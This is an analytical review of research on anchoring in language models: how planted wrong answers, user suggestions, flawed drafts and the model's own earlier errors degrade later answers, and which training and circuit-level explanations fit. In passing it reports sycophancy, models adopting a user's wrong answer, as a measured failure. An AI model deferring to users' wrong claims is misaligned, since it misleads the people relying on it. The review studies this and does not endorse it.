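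On GPQA-Diamond, the share of wrong answers that matched the planted one was well above the roughly one third expected by chance in nearly every case. Across seven open models, it ranged from 45% to 87% after two wrong earlier answers, from 75% to 98.98% after ten, and from 35% to 89% after a single wrong suggestion from the user. Nam and colleagues summarise these results as "above 75%", which is true of all seven models only with ten repetitions. Gemma2-2B's 35% is about what chance would give, and its answers were as varied after the suggestion as before, so the suggestion seems to have had almost no effect on it.

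Qwen2.5-3B scored 7% on GPQA-Diamond when the user suggested a wrong answer, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, and 89% of its wrong answers matched the user's suggestion. These matches are the clearest evidence of anchoring in either study.

The invented histories are harder to interpret. Ten copies of a question with the same short answer make a strong pattern, and the model may be continuing it without relying on the answer as a conclusion. Real users who repeat a question usually aren't satisfied with the first reply, and real replies normally include some working. The results for one or two repetitions are therefore more relevant to ordinary conversations than those for ten.

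### Does being good at a problem protect the model?

Nam and colleagues measured how well a model's accuracy on each problem without a planted answer predicted its accuracy on the same problem with one. On the geometry problems, the correlation for GPT-4.1 was weak, at 0.13 after two wrong earlier answers and 0.22 after a user's suggestion. It was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52 and 0.74) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73 and 0.70). Their conclusion that a model's initial competence is not strongly correlated with its susceptibility therefore fits GPT-4.1 better than the other two models.

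The correlations for small models mostly shrink as the number of repetitions grows. This is weak evidence about competence, because accuracy may by then be so low on nearly every problem that there is little variation left to predict. This kind of correlation also doesn't measure susceptibility directly. A model whose accuracy fell by exactly 20 points on every problem would have a perfect correlation but still be easy to mislead.

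The geometry results give some reason to think that competence helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest initial accuracy and lost the least, and Qwen3-4B barely changed on the science test that was easy for it. This fits Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman's finding that confidence makes a model harder to anchor. But competence and confidence are not the same thing, and three commercial models are too few to settle the question.

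### Agreeing with the user or with its own record

A model that repeats a user's wrong answer may be deferring to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. When a model repeats its own earlier answer, there is no user's view to defer to, so the cause must be something else. On the controversial claims, the model's own earlier answer seems to have a larger effect than the user's view. On average, the models departed from their usual view 28% of the time when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and 18% of the time when the user held it.

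However, the opposite view appeared twice in the assistant's turns and only once in the user's. Repetition strengthens the effect, so this alone could explain the difference. The difference was also very small for GPT-4.1, at 21% against 20%. The multiple-choice tests allow a fairer comparison because they use one wrong answer from either the model or the user. In those tests, the user's error did more harm on average to all three small models. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 58% to 48% after one wrong answer of its own and to 28% after one from the user. In geometry, the user's single suggestion also hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than two earlier answers did. These results don't support a general rule that models defer more to themselves than to users.

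Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error the same and changed only who appeared to have made it. In the simplest example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui's measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The 14 open models without extended reasoning were much better at correcting the user's errors than their own, with an average gap of 64.5%. For reasoning models, the gap was small or even negative.

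This does not contradict the multiple-choice results, because the set-ups differ. In Tsui's experiment the model has to interrupt a reply it has apparently already begun, whereas Nam and colleagues always let it start a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who states the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Tsui also planted the errors. When Tsui instead took mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from the user, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The rest may have been too hard for the models to catch, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use.

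Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used the model's real first answer rather than an invented one. They asked the model which of two numbers was the latitude of a city, then asked for a final answer with the first one either visible or replaced with "xx". The second prompt could also include advice attributed to a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and no advice opposed it, the model never changed its answer.

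In the same experiment, the models gave more weight to advice that contradicted their first answer than to advice that supported it, and more than the rules of probability would recommend. Seeing their first answer also made them more likely to keep it, so the outcome when a user challenges a model's earlier mistake depends on which of the two influences is stronger.

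## Do a model's own earlier errors cause later ones?

A model's own earlier errors do cause later ones on a simple arithmetic task, at least in models that answer without extended reasoning. Reasoning models did not show this effect on the same task, but wrong drafts clearly harm many of them on other tasks, an effect called "contextual drag" that Cheng and colleagues measured.

An early error can cause later ones in two ways. It can carry over, as when a wrong subtotal makes the total on a bill wrong even though the final addition is right. It can also make the model more likely to make new errors on later steps. Detecting this second effect requires knowing how many errors the model would make on a long task without it.

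### The constant-error formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, each step is independent of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

For p = 0.99 this is −0.693 ÷ −0.01005, or about 69 steps. It is about 7 steps for p = 0.9 and about 693 for p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, the formula is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete.

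Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can matter a great deal. They also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one reply while still getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Run backwards, the formula turns these lengths into roughly one error in 10,000 steps and one in 2,000. (The models may slip more often than that and catch some of the slips, which the formula doesn't allow for.)

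The formula also assumes that step 90 is no harder for the model than step 1. That turned out to be false.

### A running total over many turns

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that a model could fail only by carrying out known instructions incorrectly. Their prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model replies with only the running total.

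Suppose "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, and the user names them one at a time. The correct replies are the running totals 88, 57 and −7. If the model wrongly writes 67 on the second turn and then 3 on the third, its third total is wrong but the step is right, because 67 − 64 = 3. *Turn accuracy* counts the third turn as correct because it measures only whether the model made the right change to its previous total. It therefore excludes errors carried over from earlier turns.

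The main test used one word per turn and seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which were not allowed to write out their working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it got about 95.5% of turns right or fewer. Accuracy per turn also fell steadily as the conversation went on.

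When the researchers tested number lookup and two-number addition separately, the models stayed close to perfect over many turns. They did worse when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Rewriting the model's history

A model's accuracy per turn could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. Observing ordinary conversations can't separate these causes, since by turn 100 the context is longer and also contains more errors. Comparing runs with many early errors to runs with few doesn't help much either, because some runs may use numbers that are harder for the model throughout.

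Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with totals they wrote in the same format, chose what share of those totals would be wrong, and measured accuracy on a fixed later turn.

If the model does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 with no errors in the history, its own mistakes can't be the reason, so the drop measures the effect of length. The researchers then kept the turn at 100 and raised the share of wrong totals in the history. The length and format of the conversation stay the same, and because the researchers set the share of errors, it doesn't depend on how hard the task was for the model. Any further drop, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*, comes from the errors.

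Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell both with length and with earlier errors. Larger models coped better with length, and models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so size did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also write at one point that scaling increases self-conditioning. That is harder to establish, because a model that starts near 100% can lose more accuracy than one whose accuracy has already dropped with length.

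Zhang and colleagues had already described in 2023 how a model's hallucinations can "snowball", with earlier errors leading to later ones. Rewriting the histories also lets researchers control the number of errors. As with Nam and colleagues' invented conversations, the milder versions are the most relevant to ordinary use, because a record full of wrong totals is a reason to doubt that the prompt's instructions still apply.

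Self-conditioning also can't explain a model's first mistake, because until then its history contains no errors. The length given by the formula, at which half the runs are still free of mistakes, therefore depends only on how the model performs with no errors in its history. This means Qwen3-32B's failure within 15 turns is not evidence of self-conditioning. The effect shows up in how many more mistakes follow the first.

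Self-conditioning can raise a model's error rate without making the model collapse, and the size of the increase depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error rate is 1% plus half the share of earlier turns that were wrong. The rate then climbs towards 2% and levels off there, since 1% plus half of 2% is 2%. If the feedback is nine-tenths instead of a half, the rate climbs towards 10%.

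Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work, using records of failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are only suggestive, because Sinha and colleagues searched for annotations about agents that repeated a mistake, and an agent may do that because it doesn't know what else to do. They also had no versions of the runs with the first mistake removed for comparison.

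### Thinking removed the effect on this task

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier totals was wrong, even when all of them were.

Writing out the steps was not enough to achieve this. The researchers also asked Gemma 3 models, which have no separate thinking mode, to work step by step. These models soon stopped showing their working if the earlier replies contained none, so the researchers had to leave it in the history. They then generated histories with faulty working, and accuracy still fell as the errors increased.

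Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Qwen3 thinking models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and may weaken the tendency to continue patterns in the context. The software also deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they calculate afresh on the next one. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

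That last observation is hard to reconcile with the scoring. A model that ignores its old totals has to add up all the numbers from the start, which gives the true total. But if the previous total in the history was wrong, turn accuracy should count the change from it to the true total as an error. Either the scoring was more lenient than the definition, or the models used the latest total without rechecking it. The result is clear, but it doesn't establish that the models avoided the errors by not looking at them.

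### A wrong step inside the reasoning

In the running-total task, the errors are in the model's earlier replies. A reasoning model also makes mistakes during its current reasoning, and nothing deletes them. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning to test whether their final answers depended on that reasoning. Researchers have since tested whether models recover from such mistakes.

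Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest such test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used nine open reasoning models and 600 olympiad mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's successful reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and either changed the last step or added a new one. The model then continued from that point eight times for each change. A problem counted as recovered if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

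One problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is written in front of it. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) The researchers inserted a false claim into one model's reasoning, that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model then wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation in the problem.

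Most models almost always recovered from most kinds of change, though somewhat less often when the change came early. The two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time after five successive wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

In these tests, recovery seemed to depend mostly on the ability of the model continuing the reasoning, and little on which model had written it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 67.1% of problems when it continued altered reasoning from the much stronger QwQ-32B, and on 65.3% when it continued its own. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% when it continued the small model's reasoning.

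Recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the error wasn't the cause.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help the model recover. They became more frequent right after a change to its reasoning and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, most of the doubt disappeared, and accuracy fell more consistently than after outright errors. The paraphrase also changed other aspects of the style, so this doesn't prove that removing the doubt lowered accuracy.

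The test may have been easy, because the model had already solved every problem and the change came after reasoning that was leading to the right answer. Also, a language model wrote the "wrong" steps, and not all are wrong. The published example for the problem above states that the new number is 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, which is what the problem says. If many of the inserted steps were like this, the recovery rate for wrong steps is too high.

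Models find it much harder to overcome their own mistakes than inserted ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models reasoning about images reached the right answer despite at least one detected failure along the way. Thinking models did so 23.0% of the time on a set of visual puzzles and 45.9% of the time on a visual mathematics test. On the puzzles this was two to three times the rate for ordinary models, but on the mathematics test the two kinds recovered about equally often. When no failure was detected, both kinds were right 96% to 99% of the time. We can't conclude from these figures that the first failure caused the wrong answer, because failures are more common on problems the model can't solve. But they are a better guide to how often models recover in practice than results from inserted errors.

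An error at the very start seems to be more serious. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) made a small change to a correct first step and let the model continue after the word "Alternatively", which invites it to try something else. Accuracy dropped substantially. One likely reason is that the first step in this experiment already leads to a predicted answer, which tends to match the final one. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts an unhelpful thought before the model has written anything, so the model has no sound reasoning of its own to return to. Von Recum and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that reasoning models struggle to recover from misleading openings of this kind.

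### Why do the results on thinking disagree?

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were among the reasoning models that lost accuracy when Cheng and colleagues showed them a wrong draft, yet thinking protected the Qwen3 family in the running-total task. A difference in model family therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. The table lists the conditions.

| Study and models | Wrong material in the context | Does it answer the current question? | Told to check it? | Effect on accuracy |
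|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues: Qwen3 with thinking | Bare totals from earlier turns | No | No | None |
| Cheng and colleagues: Qwen3-8B and 32B | A written solution | Yes | Yes | Down 24–25 points (AIME 2024) |
| Nam and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | A bare answer, shown as the model's own earlier reply | Yes | No | Down (geometry; the average loss across three commercial models was 37%) |
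| von Recum and colleagues: nine open models | One step in the current reasoning | Partly | No | Small for most models |

Deleting old reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues' drafts didn't include the extended reasoning either, and they still did harm. The drafts did contain written working, while the running totals were only numbers. However, the earlier answers that Nam and colleagues invented were bare as well, and they lowered accuracy on the geometry problems in all three commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does think before it answers. (Nam and colleagues limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens, so a longer calculation might have helped.)

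The instruction to inspect the draft doesn't explain the Qwen3 results. Removing it raised both models' scores by only 2 to 4 points on the 2025 HMMT contest and lowered them on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, from 27.1% to 18.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 22.7% for Qwen3-32B. Sinha and colleagues instead told their models to check the previous total on every turn. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

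Whether the model consults the old answer probably matters more, and that may depend on which question the old answer was for. A wrong total from turn 40 answers a different question from the one at turn 100, and the model still has all the numbers it needs to recalculate. But a wrong solution to the contest problem the model is now working on is a possible answer, and to replace it, the model must solve a problem it often fails. This would explain the first three rows of the table. It would also explain the fourth if difficulty matters too, since von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that the models could solve. This is only an interpretation, because none of these experiments changes one condition while holding the others fixed. A direct test would give the same thinking model the same wrong value twice, once as the answer to an earlier question and once as the answer to the current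 one.

### Early answers in conversation

People often explain what they want over several messages, and a model that answers after the first one has to guess the rest. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will need to have 60. The split version mentions the melting last. A model that answers before then will give 3 hours, which is correct based on the information so far. With the melting included, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs 5 hours.

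"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with another model playing the user and revealing at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Listing the same pieces in a single message gave about 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

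Most of the loss was in consistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile for each instruction) fell by 16%, and the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi conclude that when models take a wrong turn in a conversation, they "get lost and do not recover".

Their most direct evidence for early commitment compares conversations by when the model first attempted an answer, and is available only for code and mathematics. Conversations with a first attempt in the first fifth of the turns had an average score of 30.9. The average rose with each later fifth, to 64.4 for the last. This is a correlation, and some problems may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to solve. However, a conversation ended as soon as any attempt was correct, so a model that started early had more chances to be right. This may have biased the comparison in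 favor of early attempts, but they still scored lower.

The length of the answers also suggests that models keep old assumptions. Answers grew longer over successive attempts, and even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once.

A small follow-up test comes closer to a clean-slate comparison. After a split conversation, the simulated user restated every piece in one final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this recap, against 90.9 when the same list was the whole conversation. The final message was equivalent in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes from the earlier turns.

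A later error follows the user's incomplete messages as well as the model's own premature answers. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the root problem is a failure to understand what the user intends rather than a lack of ability or reliability in the model. That could explain why models answer too soon, but the early answer could still cause further errors.

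Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, separated the effect of the model's earlier replies from that of the incomplete user messages by repeating the split mathematics problems with a placeholder for each earlier reply. Accuracy partly recovered even though the user's messages were just as incomplete, so the replies caused part of the loss. In several of the conversations they inspected, the model had invented a detail in an early reply and carried it through to a wrong final answer.

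They also looked for errors and habits carried over from earlier replies in 150 real conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote the new responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them, flagging 14.3% of the turns. Most often, the model had kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user asked for something else. Most of the flagged turns did not involve wrong values.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues checked whether length alone was responsible by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerating the flagged responses. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they tested. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't carry over a detail from a reply that is no longer there. Some of the flags might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered a second time with its original replies in place.

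## Why does a wrong value keep its influence?

There are three main explanations. Training may teach a model to continue text consistently with what came before, including any errors. Particular parts of the network may carry a value from the prompt to the answer. Or relying on the context may be sensible, because what people put in a prompt is usually right. All three can be true at once, but they imply different results in two cases that experimenters have tested.

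| Explanation | A value labelled "this is wrong" | A wrong option picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Training to continue text | Loses some influence, but the value is still part of the text | Attracts answers, and more so when repeated |
| Internal components | Keeps its influence unless the label changes what the components pass on | Attracts answers if the components copy whatever is in the prompt |
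| Reasonable trust | Loses its influence, if the label is credible | Attracts answers when the model is unsure and the source seems reliable |

### Training to continue text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Texts tend to be consistent in their mistakes as well as their style. A worked calculation with one error is more likely than average to contain another, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to further errors after the first.

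Suppose that 90% of the calculations in the training data come from careful writers, who get 1% of steps wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. The chance that the first step is wrong is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. If it is wrong, the chance that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 77% (0.03 ÷ 0.039), and the chance that the next step is wrong rises to about 23%. A model that had learned to predict this data perfectly would make more mistakes after a mistake, even if it could do every step correctly.

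Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that next-token training necessarily makes a model adapt to its context, especially when each training text comes from one of several sources and the model has to infer which one. Their experiments with synthetic data agree with this theory.

Sinha and colleagues hypothesized that training on next-token prediction causes self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate after earlier errors. Their experiments with rewritten histories show that errors in the context cause further errors, but they do not show that next-token prediction is the reason. The Qwen3 thinking models also began with this kind of training but did not show the effect. If the hypothesis is right, later training can therefore override the tendency, at least when the model is keeping a running total.

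A proper test has to change the training. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. The researchers gave each training question eight documents and varied whether none, four or all eight came from the question's own field. In the test, the documents supported the right answer, supported a wrong answer or were absent.

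Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents were right, but worse when they were misleading or missing. The number of documents was always the same, so the difference came from how useful they were. This is the most direct evidence that training can create a harmful reliance on context. However, the models were fairly small, and the misleading material consisted of documents rather than a wrong answer or a failed solution.

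These models learned to use the context because it helped them get the answer during training, rather than learning to be consistent for its own sake. Their reliance on context is therefore close to reasonable trust.

Useful context doesn't always have this effect. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi also trained very small models from scratch on four artificial tasks, varying the number of worked examples in the context. Reliance on the examples grew steadily for operations on bits and on character strings. It did not change for arithmetic modulo 10, and for a simple letter-shifting cipher it changed only at the longest context. The researchers suggest that reliance grows when the examples offer an easier solution than learning the rule. The evidence for this is correlational. Their measure of solution complexity fell in the two tasks where reliance grew, but they did not vary complexity independently.

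The tendency may come from pretraining or from the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the harm from wrong drafts to habits learned in pretraining, but did not test this. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 biases, including anchoring. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times with different random seeds. If instruction data caused the biases, models that shared it should have had similar biases.

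The models resembled each other more when they came from the same pretrained model than when they shared instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly groups separate, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had trained on two shared instruction datasets showed the same pattern.

Even 0.104 is a weak separation. The swap tests the effect of instruction data experimentally, but the evidence about pretraining is correlational, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the researchers did not vary the pretraining data alone. The score also combines all 32 biases, so anchoring on its own could follow a different pattern.

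### Tracing the value through the network

Even if training creates the influence, some part of the network has to carry it. Language models are built from layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward networks process each position separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

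Activation patching, the method that Huang and colleagues used, runs the model on a corrupted prompt, such as one with an anchor added, but restores one component's output from a clean run and measures how far the answer moves back. Each component needs a separate run, so testing the connections between components as well takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching instead estimates the result by multiplying the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs by the slope, which is how much the answer's score changes per unit of that output. If the outputs differ by 0.5 and the slope is 0.8, the estimated effect is 0.4. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components. The estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between the two prompts, so a refined version averages the slope over several points in between.

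In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman applied these methods to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in both raw and instruction-tuned versions. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. For one question, the true value was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The corrupted prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors. The clean prompt had the same sentence with a string of Xs in place of the number.

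The anchor lowered the model's raw score for the correct option relative to its score for the anchor option in all four models, but by very different amounts. With a high anchor, the average reduction was 7.1 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which multiplies the odds of the anchor option against the correct one by about 1,200. In the raw Llama model it was 0.31, a factor of about 1.4.

To check their ranking of the connections, the researchers reran the clean prompt, keeping the top-ranked connections at their clean values and giving everything else its value from the anchored run. If those connections carry the anchor's influence, the score should return to its clean level. Keeping 5% of the connections clean recovered at least 86% of the lost score for high anchors, and between 41% and 92% for low anchors, depending on the model. Keeping random sets of the same size clean recovered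 essentially nothing.

The influence seems to lie in the connections between components more than in a few biased components. On a summary measure where 1 is the best possible recovery, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the corresponding method for whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Most of the top connections ran between attention heads. Connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks made up 18% to 31% of the top connections, though they are 4% to 5% of all connections.

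About two-thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high anchors, and each set worked nearly as well for the other kind of anchor across the full range of set sizes. The sets transferred less reliably between the raw and instruction-tuned versions of a model. For low anchors in the raw Qwen model, recovery fell from 92% to 29% when the researchers used the 5% of connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version. The most important connections were in earlier layers in the Llama models and in middle to late layers in the Qwen models, so the "shallow" effect that Huang and colleagues reported for a Llama model may not hold for other models.

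These interventions give causal evidence about which pathways carry the anchor's influence in four fairly small models, but they don't show that those pathways are specific to anchoring. The anchor is one of the nine options, so a mechanism that matches a number in the prompt to the same number in the list could produce the whole result. That mechanism would be useful whenever the number in the prompt was the answer. Repeating the experiment with relevant numbers would help to settle this. The score difference is also an imperfect measure of anchoring, since in the instruction-tuned Llama model its correlation with the actual shift in estimates was only 0.18 for high anchors.

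### When the context contradicts what the model has learned

Related research examines what happens when the context contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Earlier work divided the important attention heads into "memory heads", which promote the learned answer, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. If each head did only one of these jobs, switching off the context heads would be an easy way to protect a model from wrong values in the prompt.

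Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can support both the false answer in a prompt and the correct answer learned in training. Their prompts gave a country the wrong capital, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph with supporting evidence, and then asked for the capital. They switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b, a small open model, and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

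In the single-sentence version, switching off any of the four strongest memory heads raised the probability of the false capital by 0.11 to 0.18, as expected of heads that promote learned knowledge. With the coherent paragraph, two of these heads promoted the false capital instead. Switching them off lowered the false capital's probability, by 0.13 for one head and 0.17 for the other, and raised the true capital's.

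Helpful changes also interfered with each other. With the coherent paragraph, the model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong think this happens because a head's effect depends on its input from earlier layers. They also analyse a simplified model mathematically and show that standard training encourages heads with both roles.

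This makes it unlikely that a model has an "anchoring part" that developers could remove without damage. Attention as a whole may still contribute more to context reliance than the feed-forward networks do. Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated their training with eight relevant documents on some of the smaller Qwen3 models, updating either only attention or only the feed-forward networks. The models with updated attention gained more from correct documents and lost more from misleading ones, while those with updated feed-forward networks did better without documents. After training with relevant documents, models also directed more attention to the context in the test, but this observation is only correlational.

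### Following the context is often reasonable

Suppose a model works out one answer to a problem and a note in its context gives another, so that at most one of them is right. The model's own calculation is right with probability 0.8 and the note with probability 0.9, and the two make their errors independently. There are two cases to compare:

- the note is right and the model is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
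- the model is right and the note is wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The odds favour the note by 0.18 to 0.08, or 9 to 4, so the model should give up its own answer. Both could also be wrong, but that doesn't favour either. If the note is right only half the time, the odds are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the note to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the model, so the model should keep its answer. When the errors are independent, the model should always choose the more reliable source.

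Experiments that plant only wrong values measure the harm of following the context but not the benefit. For example, if a note is right 90% of the time, a model that always follows it gets 90% of problems right, while a model that ignores it might get 80%. But on only the problems where the note is wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 80%.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) added a cue to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert, a majority, a student or an AI had chosen a certain option. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 49.9% with a neutral filler sentence. It rose 35 points to 84.9% when an expert endorsed the right option, and fell about 20 points to 30.0% when an expert endorsed a wrong one. At those rates, expert cues improve accuracy overall if they are right more than about 36% of the time.

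The stated source also mattered, as the trust explanation predicts. Gemma switched to a wrong option attributed to an expert on 66% of the questions it had answered correctly without a cue, and Claude and Qwen did so on 37% of theirs. When the cue attributed the same wrong option to an AI, Claude followed it 1.3% of the time. Across the models, the expert's influence was 28.6 points greater than the majority's. However, the cues differed in wording as well as source. The small rates are also hard to interpret because there is no figure for how often models switched to the same option after the filler sentence.

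How much a model trusts the context should also depend on what it already knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B on general knowledge and on quantities invented for the experiment, such as facts about made-up commodities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, so the model essentially returned the anchor when it had no relevant knowledge. Telling the model it was in a study of anchoring bias did not reduce the effect.

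Bose points out that this could be a rational use of the only information available. The results fit that explanation, but they come from one model, on questions where it had either complete knowledge or none. The informative cases would be questions the model knows something about but is unsure of, where both the number and the model's own estimate deserve some weight.

Reasonable trust can't explain every case. A slot machine's number is irrelevant to a duration in days, yet it moved the answers of all four models in the patching study. Jhang's results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fit this explanation much better, since those models mostly ignored a number described as random and followed the same number when the prompt called it reliable. Trust also gives a model no special reason to stick to its own earlier answer, because if it has learned nothing since, a fresh answer is just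 as likely to be right.

Whether a model should give its context more weight than its learned knowledge also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the two did little harm on tasks that need little knowledge but substantial harm on tasks that need a lot. Training a model to rely less on its context in general would make it worse at tasks such as summarising a document, where the context should decide the answer.

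### Labelled errors and random options

If a model follows the context only because the context is usually right, a credible label marking a draft as wrong should make the model prefer its own answer. Suppose the label reduces the chance that the draft is right to 2%. In the calculation above, the odds are then 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 for the model's answer against 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 for the draft, or nearly 200 to 1.

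In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B were far less accurate on the AIME problems with a wrong draft than without one, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. A model can reasonably borrow sound steps from a solution whose final answer is wrong, which might explain why the new attempts resembled the draft. But sensible borrowing should not make a model less accurate than it is without a draft, so reasonable trust can't be the whole explanation for these models.

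It's harder to say which of the other explanations the result supports. Training text often contains a mistake, a correction and then the right answer, so we might expect a good predictor to move away from a labelled error. But the training explanation is vague enough to fit either outcome. The component explanation fits if the relevant heads keep copying steps from the draft despite the label, but the patching study used irrelevant numbers and no labels, so we can't tell from it whether they do.

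Labels and warnings sometimes reduce a wrong value's influence. In a classification task from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, GPT-4.1 judged 219 items, with or without information that included an earlier judge's wrong label. The information raised agreement with the wrong label by 7.3 percentage points. When the prompt also contained a warning, the increase was only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 4.1. Asking the model to reason step by step was less successful, and accuracy still fell by 5.5 points.

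The difference may arise because a wrong category is a single item that the model can ignore, whereas a worked solution contains many steps and ideas, some of them sound. This would be consistent with all three explanations, but neither experiment tested it.

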